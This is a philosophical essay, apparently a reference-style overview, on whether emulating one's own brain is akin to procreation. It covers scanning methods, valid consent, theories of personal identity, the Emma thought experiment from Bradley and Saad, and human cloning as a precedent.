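# Making an emulation of one's own brain as an act of procreation

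## What it means to have one's brain emulated, and who consents to what

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of reproducing a particular brain in software, closely enough that the software behaves, and perhaps feels, as that brain would. The resulting being would also be called an emulation. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but the proposal raises a question about consent. A person who agrees to have their brain scanned and run as software may be making a decision about their own future, as a patient does before an operation. Or they may be creating someone new, as parents do, and that new person will not have agreed to anything. The difference matters because people may take risks with their own lives that they may not take with anyone else's.

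The scanned person is the human whose brain is recorded. The maker is whoever builds and starts the emulation, whether that is the scanned person, a laboratory or a company. Self-emulation is making an emulation of one's own brain by one's own decision.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, credits Anders Sandberg with pioneering the ethics of brain emulation. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) sets out the basic idea. Researchers would record the structure of one brain at a chosen level of detail, build a software model of its physiology, and run the model on suitable hardware. According to Sandberg, a sufficiently faithful model would have essentially the same causal structure as the original brain, so the same internal events would bring about the same effects.

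Causal structure distinguishes an emulation from a good imitation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain the difference with the example of a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model could convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

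Zanichelli and colleagues describe a scan that begins while the subject is alive. Researchers record the activity of neurons, because a map of connections alone does not show how each cell responds to its inputs. After death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections that are often tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

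A connectome is a static map. To turn it into a working model, researchers give each neuron and each synapse (the junction between two neurons) a mathematical rule for responding to input, then adjust the rules until the model's activity matches recordings of brain activity. They also have to decide how much detail to include. One model might treat a neuron as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, while another might divide the same neuron into thousands of compartments. These decisions can affect who the emulation turns out to be. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that if synapses store memories, as neuroscientists suppose, then a reconstruction that misses some synapses could leave the emulation with missing or distorted memories.

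A computer runs the model by repeatedly calculating its next state from its present one, in very short steps of simulated time. The maker must also supply a simulated or robotic body so that the model receives sights and sounds and can act on its surroundings.

Slicing destroys the brain, so the biological person would not survive being emulated this way. A non-destructive scan would leave that person alive alongside the emulation, but no existing technique comes close to this. Scalp electrodes and magnetic resonance imaging can observe a living brain from outside the skull, but neither can pick out single neurons. The non-destructive scan, though hypothetical, is the more useful case for thinking about consent because it leaves two candidates for being the person who signed the consent form: the scanned person and the emulation. When the scan is destructive, only the emulation remains, and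 it is easy to accept without argument that it is the person who signed.

Research has so far reached the scale of insects. In September 2026 an international consortium published the largest whole-brain connectome to date, that of a male fruit fly. It contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). The largest comparable human sample in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Working models are less advanced than the maps. After hobbyists posted videos of the fly connectome apparently playing video games, Mineault explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had uploaded a fly, since the map gives the number of connections between cells but omits their exact strength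 and timing. Lifelike movement is also weak evidence of success. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues wired a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The simulated body walked realistically, although its walking corresponded to nothing in either animal.

Linssen and Koene hold that a faithful emulation of a human being would have sensations, self-awareness and a sense of identity, and that it might have a claim to human rights. Chomanski assumes only that conscious emulations are likely enough to deserve serious ethical thought. Mandelbaum (2022) raises the main doubt in *Everything and More*, arguing that consciousness may depend on the brain's own biology, or on chemical detail below the level of the neuron, which a wiring map would leave out. The question about consent arises only if a faithful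 emulation could be conscious and have interests, meaning that its life could go well or badly for it. Otherwise, making an emulation creates nobody whose consent could be missing.

### What valid consent does

To consent, in the sense that matters here, is to permit someone else to do something to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that people consent to an act under a certain description. A man who agrees to let a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has not thereby agreed to the same touch for another purpose.

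Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines valid consent as consent that "successfully releases someone from a duty". Surgeons ordinarily have a duty not to cut people open, and a patient's valid consent lifts that duty for one operation. By consenting, the patient waives a claim against the surgeon, but this does not make the operation wise or waive anyone else's claims. Dougherty calls the area over which someone has authority their personal domain, which includes their person and their property. A homeowner can permit a builder to knock down a wall of their own house, but cannot permit work on the house next door.

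A signature has this effect only if the person signing is informed, free and competent to decide. In one of Dougherty's cases, a physician fails to mention that removing the prostate will cause sterility. The patient signs the form although he is unwilling to become sterile, and the physician wrongs him by operating. An officer who threatens an innocent protester with prison unless they join a research study obtains no real permission, because the protester does not agree freely. A patient who agrees to an operation because a sedative from their physician has dulled their concern about risk has not validly consented, because they are not competent to decide.

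Dougherty traces all these failures to the party who wanted the permission. That party had a duty to put the other person in a good enough position to choose, and got a "yes" because they broke it. A physician who withholds a fact that would have made no difference to the patient has been negligent, but the patient cannot complain of having consented because of the omission.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to consent. Some require only that the person understand the basic nature of the act, while others also require an understanding of its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. The stricter standard would be hard to meet for emulation, because a clinic could describe the scanner accurately and still be unable to tell a client whether the client would be the one to wake up.

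Valid consent must also come from the person whose claims are at stake. Dougherty reports a common list of five conditions in bioethics: disclosure, understanding, capacity, voluntariness, and the giving of consent. The list does not separately require that the right person give it, presumably because in a hospital the person who signs is plainly the person being operated on. With emulation, it is unclear whether the person who consents is the person whose claims are at stake.

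When a patient cannot decide, medicine can rely on proxy or hypothetical consent. In proxy consent, one person consents on behalf of another who cannot, as when a relative decides for someone unconscious. Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give if someone could ask them. Neither is the same as the patient's own agreement, and each needs its own explanation of why it should count as permission.

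### Ana's signature

Ana is 45 and in good health. A clinic offers to scan her brain non-destructively and make an emulation from the scan. She reads the form, asks questions, takes a week to think, and signs. Nobody pressures her. The clinic scans her the morning she signs, and she goes home.

Some weeks later the clinic runs the model, and a being wakes in software. It remembers reading the form, thinking about it for a week, and signing it. Its last memory is of lying down in the scanner. It doesn't remember going home, because the recording stops before that. When the staff tell it that Ana is at work across town, it has to take their word for it.

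Ana's consent seems valid as far as it concerns Ana. She has released the clinic from its duties not to record the structure of her brain and not to keep and use the recording. That leaves open whether the being in the software consented.

Chomanski quotes Sandberg's observation that anybody with access to the system running an emulation could erase or change it, and that someone could copy it without its knowledge. Airline passengers also put their survival in other people's hands, but they chose to board. An emulation, Chomanski notes, can neither accept nor reject being created beforehand. So if the emulation agreed to its situation at all, the agreement must be the one Ana gave.

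On the same-person view, the emulation is the scanned person, continued in another medium. Ana's signature was therefore the emulation's own, and its relation to the clinic is roughly that of a patient who wakes after an operation they agreed to. On the new-person view, the emulation is someone else, who begins to exist when the model first runs. It remembers signing, but Ana was the one who signed, so it has not waived any rights. Which view is right depends on the correct theory of personal identity.

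The emulation's memory of signing does not settle whether it consented. A patient who signs on Monday and has forgotten it by Wednesday has still consented, and the same would be true of an emulation that lost the memory to a scanning error, provided that it really was Ana. Remembering is also not enough. Suppose that Ana had refused, and that a technician had altered the recording so that the emulation woke up remembering a signature. It would sincerely but wrongly report having agreed. Anyone who thinks that the emulation in the original story did consent needs another reason for counting Ana's act as its act.

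The clinic's description of the procedure also matters. If the staff tell Ana that she will wake up in software, and the new-person view is correct, she has signed under a false description. If she signed because of that promise, her position is much like that of Dougherty's patient who was never told about sterility, and even her own consent is in doubt. If the staff instead tell her that someone new will come to exist with her memories, the description is accurate, but she is being asked to help make a person, which no consent form for surgery asks. Ana can release the clinic from duties it owes to her, but any duties it will owe to the emulation are not obviously hers to waive, and the emulation does not yet exist to be asked. Would-be parents cannot ask their future children either, and some antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring new people into existence, base their argument on this.

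One person's consent may also be used to create more than one being. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical problems. Suppose the clinic runs five emulations from Ana's scan, keeps the most accurate and deletes the others. All five remember signing the consent form. If the signature counts as theirs, the four deleted emulations had agreed to the procedure, though perhaps without thinking of it as agreeing to their own deletion. If it counts only as Ana's, the clinic has ended four lives with the consent of a different person.

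## Is the emulation the same person or someone new?

The procreation analogy is the claim that the standards for having a child also apply to self-emulation. It can be right only if the emulation is someone other than Ana.

### The argument that one request is enough

The lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt defends the same-person view and draws a conclusion about consent from it. *What Are Mindclones?* uses "mindclone" for a software version of someone's mind that could be built from information collected about the person, without a brain scan. An emulation would copy far more of the original, so an argument that works for mindclones should work for emulations too.

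Rothblatt applies the idea to consent in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*. Together the two essays contain an argument with four premises:

1. A person is their mind, and a mind is a particular pattern of memories, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values.
2. The same pattern can exist in a brain and a computer at once, much as a telephone lets a voice be in two places.
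3. A mindclone has its original's pattern, so the two are one person existing twice.
4. People may consent to changes in themselves. Someone may authorise two or even twenty-two operations on their face, as long as no doctor has to harm them without some benefit in return.

If all four premises hold, a person's request for a mindclone is the only consent needed, and any pain or fear the mindclone feels happens to that same person.

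In the IEET essay, Rothblatt reasons differently about conscious software that isn't a copy of anyone. Its makers would be creating a new life and could claim only a right like the right to reproduce, with a guardian consenting for the new being. Rothblatt therefore accepts parenthood as the model wherever someone new begins to exist, and the disagreement is over the third premise.

The comparison with cosmetic surgery also assumes that the emulation is the same person as Ana. Surgery involves only one patient, who chooses the new face and has to live with it. If the emulation were someone else, Ana would be more like a woman who books an operation for a stranger. Small differences in memory don't settle whether the two are the same person. IEET's *How can a mindclone be an exact copy of a person's mind?* uses the test of whether their core memories match and they forget things in comparable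 ways. Ana's emulation would pass easily, even though it has no memory of going home.

### When the scan destroys the brain

Three versions of Ana's story show how the main accounts of personal identity differ. In the first, the scan destroys her brain and the clinic runs one emulation. In the second, the original version, the scan does not harm her and she goes home. In the third, the scan destroys her brain and the clinic runs the recording on two computers at once.

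| Account | What makes a later being Ana | Destructive scan | Non-destructive scan | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | Its mind derives from hers, and no other mind does | The emulation is Ana | Nobody is Ana | Nobody is Ana |
| Closest continuer | It continues her better than any rival does | The emulation is Ana | The woman who goes home is Ana | A tie, so nobody is Ana |
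| Branching identity | Its mind derives from hers, whether or not others do | The emulation was Ana | Both were Ana | Both were Ana |
| Type and token | It has her pattern (same type) or is the same physical copy (same token) | Same type, new token | The emulation is the same type but a new token | Same type, two new tokens |
| Biological view | It is the same living organism | The emulation is new | The emulation is new | Both are new |
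| Social construction | It and the people around it take it to be Ana | The emulation is Ana if they accept it | Probably only the woman who goes home | Whichever they accept, if any |
| Parfit's view | Identity matters less than the continuation of her psychology | Her psychology continues | It continues in both | It continues in both |

The destructive scan is the easiest case for the same-person view. On the psychological view, a later person is Ana if their mental states resemble hers and come from hers, much as her states today come from her states yesterday. The emulation meets that condition.

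Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, rejects the condition itself. He argues that human beings are material things, most likely organisms. A material thing can replace all its matter gradually, as a living body does, but it cannot survive losing all of it at once. Nobody can send a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message. Whether or not the scan kills the organism, the organism stays behind and only information reaches the computer. If Olson is right, the emulation is someone new in all three cases.

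Olson also imagines two societies devoted to the philosopher Wittgenstein, each with a copy of the same brain scan. The British society wants a replica it can question about his work, because it thinks the man himself has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein back. Both would have to follow the same procedure, so if uploading moves people into computers, there is no difference between reviving him and making a replica. The example applies to Ana's consent form. "You will wake in software" and "someone with your memories will wake in software" describe the same technical steps, and the clinic could do nothing in the laboratory to make one true and the other false.

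Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, defends the view that a person can survive uploading. He imagines that aliens foresee that you will have a disabling stroke within twelve hours. They offer to make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may survive. Most of the people Walker asked preferred to save the replica. Walker stipulates that the choice is selfish, and infers that people who choose the replica must expect to survive as it. The inference is not secure, because someone might selfishly want their memories and character to continue without believing that they would be there to enjoy it.

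In Walker's other case, humanity discovers that alien machines have been replacing everyone's body with a replica every night. Few people would conclude that they were born that morning and so have no children or qualifications. This case is harder for Olson to answer, since the biological view implies that everyone who rejected that conclusion would be wrong.

People with a personal stake in the first case mostly side with Walker. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of human beings in the hope of reviving them. Of the 46 people they invited, 22 responded between April and June 2025. They asked respondents what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming a full emulation made in the best possible way. Respondents with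 no interest in biostasis for themselves could give the answer they imagined a particular person who had signed up would give.

Thirteen of the 22 respondents (59%) mostly or fully expected that emulation would be revival and allow continuity of experience, and three (14%) leaned that way. One (5%) was unsure, one (5%) leaned against, and four (18%) mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival. In total, 73% at least leaned towards survival and 23% at least leaned against it, but the sample was very small and came from a field whose members have reason to hope for survival. The question also concerned people preserved after death, so there would be no living original who could also claim to be the same person.

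Philosophers are more evenly divided. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey in which philosophers considered a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a replica elsewhere. Of those who answered, 40.1% said the traveller dies, 35.2% said the traveller survives, 10.1% were undecided and 7.5% thought there was no fact of the matter. A clinic that promised Ana she would survive would be taking a side in an unresolved dispute.

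The emulation could not settle the dispute by reporting how it felt. One of the biostasis practitioners pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, remain enthusiastic. It would say it was Ana whether it was the same person or someone new.

### When there are two candidates

If two emulations are made from one scan of Ana's brain, they have equal claims to be her. They cannot both be her in the strict sense, because they would then be identical to each other. They are not, since the clinic can switch one off while the other runs. Olson calls this the branching problem. The usual solution adds the condition that a later person is Ana only if nobody else is psychologically continuous with her at the same time.

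The added condition has an odd result in the second case, where the scan is non-destructive. Both the emulation and the woman who walks home continue Ana's psychology, so neither is Ana, and a harmless scan has ended her existence. The condition also makes consent depend on irrelevant facts. An emulation running alone would be the person who signed the form, but it would not be that person if the clinic had started a second copy in another room, even though nothing inside the first computer would be different.

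The philosopher Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory avoids the first of these results. It counts the later being that best continues Ana as Ana. That is the woman who goes home after the scan, because she has Ana's body as well as her mind, so the emulation is someone new. This matches what Ana's colleagues would think when she turned up for work. But whether the emulation is the person who signed the form still depends on a fact about someone else, which is whether the original Ana survived the scan. Walker notes that if there are two equal emulations and no surviving original, the theory provides no way to choose between them.

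Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, allows personal identity to branch. Wiley treats it as a relation that runs only backwards, from a later person to an earlier one. Asking which of two people Ana will become is therefore a badly formed question. The proper question is who each of them used to be, and both can correctly answer "Ana". Wiley compares the event to cell division, which leaves two descendants of equal standing and no original. On this account, both the emulation and Ana accurately remember signing.

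Wiley holds, however, that the two become separate people once their experiences differ, which could happen almost immediately. McKenzie and colleagues report that some supporters of branching, including Cerullo and Wiley, regard ending any branch as a death. Others think deleting a branch could be permissible if its memories survive elsewhere. Even people who agree that all five had been Ana would therefore disagree about whether it was permissible to delete the four emulations discarded in the earlier example.

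The philosopher David Lewis proposed another way to allow branching. He held that when one person seems to split into two, there were two people all along, who shared every stage of life before the split. If so, both of them signed Ana's form, and running the scan created nobody. The drawback is that, on this view, the number of people in the room when Ana signed depends on how many times the clinic later runs the scan. Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, rejects Lewis's account and argues that persons, like words, can be counted in two ways.

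The word "the" may appear twenty times on a page, but it is still one word. Philosophers call the word a type and each printed appearance a token. Walker suggests that Ana is likewise both a type, meaning a psychological pattern, and a particular physical token of it. The emulation is a new token of the same type, whereas the woman who goes home is the same type and the same token.

In this sense Rothblatt's third premise is true, but the argument about consent may need a different sense. Olson objects that a pattern, like a number or a colour, cannot fall asleep or wake up, so it cannot be a conscious being. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects of this kind, which can have many instances, as a book can have many copies. If patterns do not feel anything, then any suffering belongs to a token, and the token in the computer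 did not exist when Ana signed.

Walker has a practical reason for giving the type some weight. If courts treated every replica as a new person, a murderer could step into a machine that destroyed his body and built a copy, and the copy would be innocent. Letting the copy go free would encourage murder. That may justify holding the copy liable, but it doesn't show that the copy killed anybody. It also gives no comparable reason to treat an emulation of Ana as having signed a form that she signed, so the emulation could be liable for her crimes without inheriting her permissions.

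### One suffers and the other does not

The difficulty for the same-person view is clearest when only one of the two is suffering. Suppose a fault in the simulated body leaves the emulation in severe pain for an hour, while Ana, whose brain was emulated, is comfortable and unaware of the problem. If they are one person, that person is in severe pain and comfortable at the same time.

A reader of *What Are Mindclones?* raised this objection. Rothblatt granted that a person and their mindclone can each feel pains that the other does not, but replied that last year's self also felt pains that today's self does not, and those two selves are still one person.

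But last year's Ana became this year's Ana, who remembers the pain and lives with its results. Ana will never become the emulation, and what it goes through on Tuesday will never be part of her past. Rothblatt expects most mindclones and originals to share their memories constantly, in which case Ana would at least remember the pain afterwards. Yet Rothblatt also holds that the two remain one person even if they live apart for years, like a traveller whom an old friend still recognises after ten years in Ethiopia and ten more in China. But the traveller has lived through both decades, while neither Ana nor the emulation will have lived through both of their lives.

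Rothblatt's *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* (2012) adds that one brain already contains conflicting thoughts and feelings, as when people say they are "of two minds". But in ordinary indecision one person feels drawn both ways and has to choose, whereas Ana does not feel the emulation's pain.

The separation between the original person and the emulation removes an ordinary safeguard. A patient who consents to a risky operation has a reason to take the risk seriously, because they will suffer if it fails. After a non-destructive scan, the person who consented is safe from whatever the clinic does to the emulation.

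The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that cases like these show that identity is less important than it seems. In his view, what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's memories and character, which can link one earlier person to several later ones. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* compares uploading to the splitting of an early embryo into identical twins. Its answer to whether the embryo survives is "Yes, and also no." It similarly suggests that a person considering an upload would do better to ask whether what matters to them will continue.

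That may help Ana decide whether to go ahead, but it does not show that the emulation consented. Ana can care about her sister's future as much as her own and still be unable to waive her sister's claims. A follower of Parfit would need to show that psychological continuity gives an earlier person authority over a later one, not only a reason to care about them.

Bamford and Danaher (2017) argue in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)* that personal identity is largely a social construction, which depends on relationships and collective belief as well as on psychology. Their main example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists look for a child who seems to remember the previous Dalai Lama's life or recognises his possessions, and his predecessor's disciples then bring the child up in the role. The child comes to think of himself as the same person, and his society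 agrees.

By this standard, an emulation started soon after a destructive scan, in a lifelike robot body, might well count as Ana, because it could take her place in her job and her marriage. After a non-destructive scan it probably would not, since Ana would still occupy both. If there were two emulations, the community would have to choose between them. Tibetan tradition uses a form of divination with balls of dough to choose between rival candidates.

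Bamford and Danaher describe how people come to accept an identity, and they say they are not defending the practice. Their account may well predict how courts and families would treat an emulation, although public opinion could be divided. According to UC Santa Barbara, a 2023 study led by the psychologist John Protzko found that people disagree about whether a mind moved into a new body keeps obligations such as debts. But collective belief is a troubling basis for consent, because a society that found emulations useful could make their consent valid by agreeing that they had given it.

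### Can the emulation take the signature back?

Branching identity supports the claim that the emulation consented better than the other accounts do. If it is correct, the two branches were one person until they split, so Ana's signature is an earlier act in the emulation's own life. People often make commitments that bind their later selves, and the link between the two selves is unusually close here because the emulation's last memories are of the morning she signed.

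If the clinic holds the emulation to Ana's agreement because the emulation is Ana, it must also let the emulation withdraw consent, as Ana could. Patients may change their minds before an operation, and volunteers may leave a medical study halfway through. Withdrawal would not undo the first run, but it would end the clinic's permission for anything further, such as more experiments or copies.

The clinic might ask Ana to sign away this right in advance. There is a medical precedent for this. Some arrangements let people with recurring mental illness instruct their doctors to override a refusal they expect to make during a future episode, because the illness will impair their judgement. But a faithful emulation would reason as well as Ana does, so its refusal would deserve the same respect as hers.

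Ana signed the form too, and she might later tell the clinic to stop using her recording while the emulation wants to carry on. On Wiley's account they are now two people, so each can withdraw consent only for themselves. If they were still one person, the clinic would have contradictory instructions from the same client. Branching identity therefore agrees with the new-person view that Ana's decisions after the split are not the emulation's. The two views disagree only about whether her signature before the split was also the emulation's.

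Rothblatt foresees such conflicts and proposes a legal remedy. A version of a person that wanted its own legal identity could go to court, where experts would certify that it had become different enough from its predecessor to count as a new person. It would then receive something like a birth certificate. Rothblatt compares the process to no-fault divorce, and to a child suing for separation from a seriously dysfunctional parent.

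The proposal concedes that Ana and her emulation can have opposing interests, but its test would deny separate status to the emulations that most need it. An emulation in severe pain an hour after waking would still have almost exactly Ana's memories and character, so the experts would have little reason to certify it as someone else. Divorce law, by comparison, does not require a spouse to prove that they no longer resemble their partner.

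## How far making an emulation resembles having a child

If the new-person view is correct, Ana and the clinic have brought a person into existence. People ordinarily do that by having children, which suggests an argument for the procreation analogy:

1. When the clinic first runs the model, a new person begins to exist.
2. Other people decided that this person would exist and, to a large extent, what they would be like.
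3. Nobody could have asked this person beforehand.
4. The same is true of a child, and that is why special moral standards apply to having one.
5. The same standards therefore apply to making an emulation.

The argument depends on the fourth premise, because having a child also has other features. Children start out helpless and grow up slowly, usually among people who love them, and nobody can tell in advance how they will turn out. If the standards for parents depend on those features, they may not suit a being who wakes up aged 45 with a profession.

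*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Bostrom, 2001) sets out standards of this kind for anyone who makes a mind. Under these standards, it is generally wrong to create a person whose life one expects not to be worth living. Creators have some reason to choose the being with the best prospects among those they could create, and they must make fair provision for it. How a being came to exist makes no difference to its moral status, so Ana's emulation would count as much as a child of hers, or as Ana herself.

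### Permission to create and duties to the created

Some people would use the analogy to defend copying oneself. Adults may have children without a government's approval, so perhaps they may copy themselves too. Supporters of human reproductive cloning, which would produce a child with the genes of one existing person, have long argued this way, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists procreative liberty among their main themes. In the United States, they could cite a 1972 Supreme Court ruling that protects the decision "whether to bear or beget a child".

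*Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, argues that reproductive freedom has limits. Nobody may exercise a right at the expense of someone else's rights, and procreation always involves someone else, the child. The freedom to decide whether to have a child does not include the freedom to have one by any means, or to choose what kind of child it will be. The ban on incest already limits reproductive freedom to protect children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* also lists whether there are any procreative rights at all among the subject's current questions.

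If Ana relies on a parent's freedom to justify her plan to a regulator, she concedes that the emulation is someone else. She can then no longer claim that the emulation agreed to everything when she signed.

Others use the analogy as a constraint on makers. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) reports the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that people who make conscious robots would be more like parents to them than like strangers. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza compared the makers' obligations to those "of parent to child or god to creature". *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) gives three grounds for the comparison: makers bring these beings into existence without their consent, shape the basic workings of their minds, and are responsible for the conditions in which they live. All three apply to Ana's clinic, which has more control over those conditions than any parent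 has because it supplies everything the emulation sees and hears.

Rothblatt thinks only the makers of wholly new digital beings are in a parent's position, with both the freedom and the duties. The IEET essay calls these beings bemans and proposes stricter safeguards for them than for mindclones. Makers would have to persuade review boards that a beman does not suffer while they assemble its mind, and Rothblatt expects a long series of small trials. Mindclones would skip most of this process and could arrive sooner.

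Ana's emulation would therefore get less protection than a being with nobody's memories, although a fault in its simulated nerves could hurt it just as much. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the emulation is Ana, which is unsettled. Wrongly treating it as Ana is usually the worse error, because the clinic would have started a new person's life without the checks it would carry out for a beman, while wrongly treating it as someone new only means taking more care than Ana asked for. The exception is a dying client, who, if the same-person view is right, could lose the chance to survive because of a year of checks.

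### A child who arrives as an adult

Parents decide for their children because children cannot yet decide for themselves, and this authority fades as the child grows up. Ana's emulation can weigh a proposal as well as Ana can from the day it wakes, so neither she nor the clinic ever has that authority over it, even if she was free to create it. Some parental duties don't apply either, since nobody has to teach the emulation to read and it can tell the staff within minutes if something hurts. But it will never outgrow its need for somebody to keep its computer running.

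The emulation also starts with a fully formed character that it did nothing to shape. Mameli (2007), in *Reproductive cloning, genetic engineering and the autonomy of the child*, observes that people are not responsible for the psychological make-up they have when they first become able to reflect on it, though they can try to change it afterwards. Ana may have spent her thirties learning to control a bad temper. The emulation has her patience and remembers the effort, but on the new-person view it made no effort itself. This doesn't excuse what it does next, since everybody starts from a character they did not choose. Bostrom would hold the emulation fully responsible for its actions and add that creators who control how someone turns out share the responsibility.

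Unlike a newborn, the emulation wakes up believing that it already has a home. It remembers a flat, a marriage and a savings account, but after a non-destructive scan all of them still belong to Ana. On the new-person view, nobody has taken these from the emulation, because it never had them, but it will still miss them. Parents cannot cause a baby this kind of loss, so the ordinary standards for having children may be too lenient here. Fair provision would at least require money and somewhere tolerable to live. Ana could share her savings with the emulation, but not her marriage, because her spouse also has a say in that.

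Because of these same memories, Ana can prepare the emulation before it exists, which parents cannot do for a child. If she spends the weeks before the scan thinking seriously about waking up as the emulation and not going home, and agrees with her family on what they will offer it, the emulation will remember doing so when it wakes up. That would not amount to its consent, but it could make the first day much less of a shock.

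Unlike parents, who take a chance on their child's temperament, Ana also knows what the emulation will enjoy and what it will find unbearable. This helps her judge whether it would be glad to exist, and gives her less excuse if she judges badly. For example, a claustrophobic client whose emulation wakes in a bare simulated room cannot blame its distress on bad luck. But Ana knows only how she copes with her own circumstances, and she has never had to live without a body or with someone else using her name.

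### Emma and the company that makes her

A company may want an emulation for reasons that have little in common with wanting a child. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company called OpenMind that produces an emulation named Emma in about 2080. OpenMind scans the brains of thousands of eager volunteers and initially sets many of Emma's parameters to averages across them, so she is not a copy of any one person. At first she can hardly think, but she becomes coherent after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error. The company then tests her, and when she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory of the test and adjusts her. Once her goals suit the company, it releases copies of her for work.

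Bradley and Saad treat the deception, confinement and forced labour in this story as separate wrongs. They argue that six reasons together make it plausible that creating Emma is also wrong. These reasons do not apply to typical parents, so people can accept that conclusion without sympathy for antinatalism. Some of the reasons do apply to Ana's emulation.

| Why creating Emma wrongs her | Whether the same is true of Ana's emulation |
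|---|---|
| The company wants to use her, and does not plan to love her or to promote her happiness for her own sake | It depends on Ana. It is true if she mainly wants someone to do her work |
| The company can foresee that it will harm her, and that the harm will not be primarily for her benefit | True of any painful test that mainly serves to improve the clinic's methods |
| The harms extend over millennia of mental processing and dwarf those in a typical human life | False of one emulation living at an ordinary pace, but possible if someone runs it for centuries |
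| Making one satisfactory Emma may mean creating and destroying many others | True if the clinic runs five emulations and deletes four |
| A company has no welfare of its own, so creating her does not enrich its life as raising children enriches a human life | False of Ana, although copying oneself may not be the same good as raising a child |
| Personal freedom does not support the company, which admits that Emma is a danger to humanity and that it would have to restrict her freedom to reproduce | Unclear. One emulation may endanger nobody, but it could claim Ana's freedom to copy itself |

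Every volunteer in the story agreed to the scan, but their consent releases OpenMind only from duties to them, not from any duties to Emma. Emma's case is simpler than Ana's in this respect, because with thousands of contributors, nobody can plausibly say that Emma is one of them and consented for herself. For the same reason, the verdict on Emma does not automatically apply to someone who copies their own brain and believes they are deciding about their own future.

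The motive for making an emulation matters less than it first seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cloning* reports that John Harris and Gregory Pence pointed out that parents have always had children for instrumental reasons, such as to continue the family name or to have support in old age. Few people object as long as the parents also value the child for itself, and the reason for having a child is a poor guide to how its parents will treat it. This defence applies better to Ana than to OpenMind. A couple who had a daughter because they wanted help on the farm may come to love her, and most do. OpenMind's employees might grow fond of Emma, but their affection would not change the company's plan, which organises her whole existence around her work.

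The purpose for which someone exists also does not reduce what others owe them. Kamm (2000), in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*, imagines that everybody else cares only about your genes and observable characteristics, so a duplicate would satisfy them just as well. You would still have the same right to life and respect. This matters in practice for emulations, because a clinic that kept the recording could actually replace a deleted emulation with another just like it.

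Copying also removes the physical limits on having children. Some participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, thought that copying might become the main way of producing digital minds unless regulators restricted it. Companies, users or the minds themselves might do the copying. If Ana may copy herself because parents may have children, her emulation, which is also an adult, can claim the same permission. An example in McCarthy's *Persons and their copies* (1999) shows why the prospect of many copies does not count against making one. Ten lost, desperately thirsty walkers find one pint of water. Each may drink some, but none may drink it all. Similarly, one emulation might be permissible even if a thousand would not be. But people copying themselves, unlike the walkers, could not see how many others there were, so they would need a rule about how many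 copies each person may make. Most societies have never imposed such a limit on parents.

It may also be hard to say who the parent is. Participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* noted that when several organisations contribute to a digital mind, there may be no clear primary producer. Ana supplies the recording, and the clinic builds and runs the model. The philosopher Rob Sparrow, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that sharing genes with a clone does not make someone its parent. Supporters of cloning would have to rely on the intention to have a child instead. If that is right, the use of Ana's brain does not make her a parent either, but her decision to have the emulation might. The clinic also decided to make the emulation, and it controls what happens next, so it cannot leave all the parental duties to her.

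### Human cloning as a precedent

Reproductive cloning is the closest earlier case in which philosophers asked what people would owe someone they had made as a copy. The usual method puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. The resulting child would be like a much younger identical twin of the person who supplied the cell. Interest grew after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. According to *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, the international consensus is against reproductive cloning, and a divided United Nations General Assembly called for a ban on it in a non-binding 2005 declaration.

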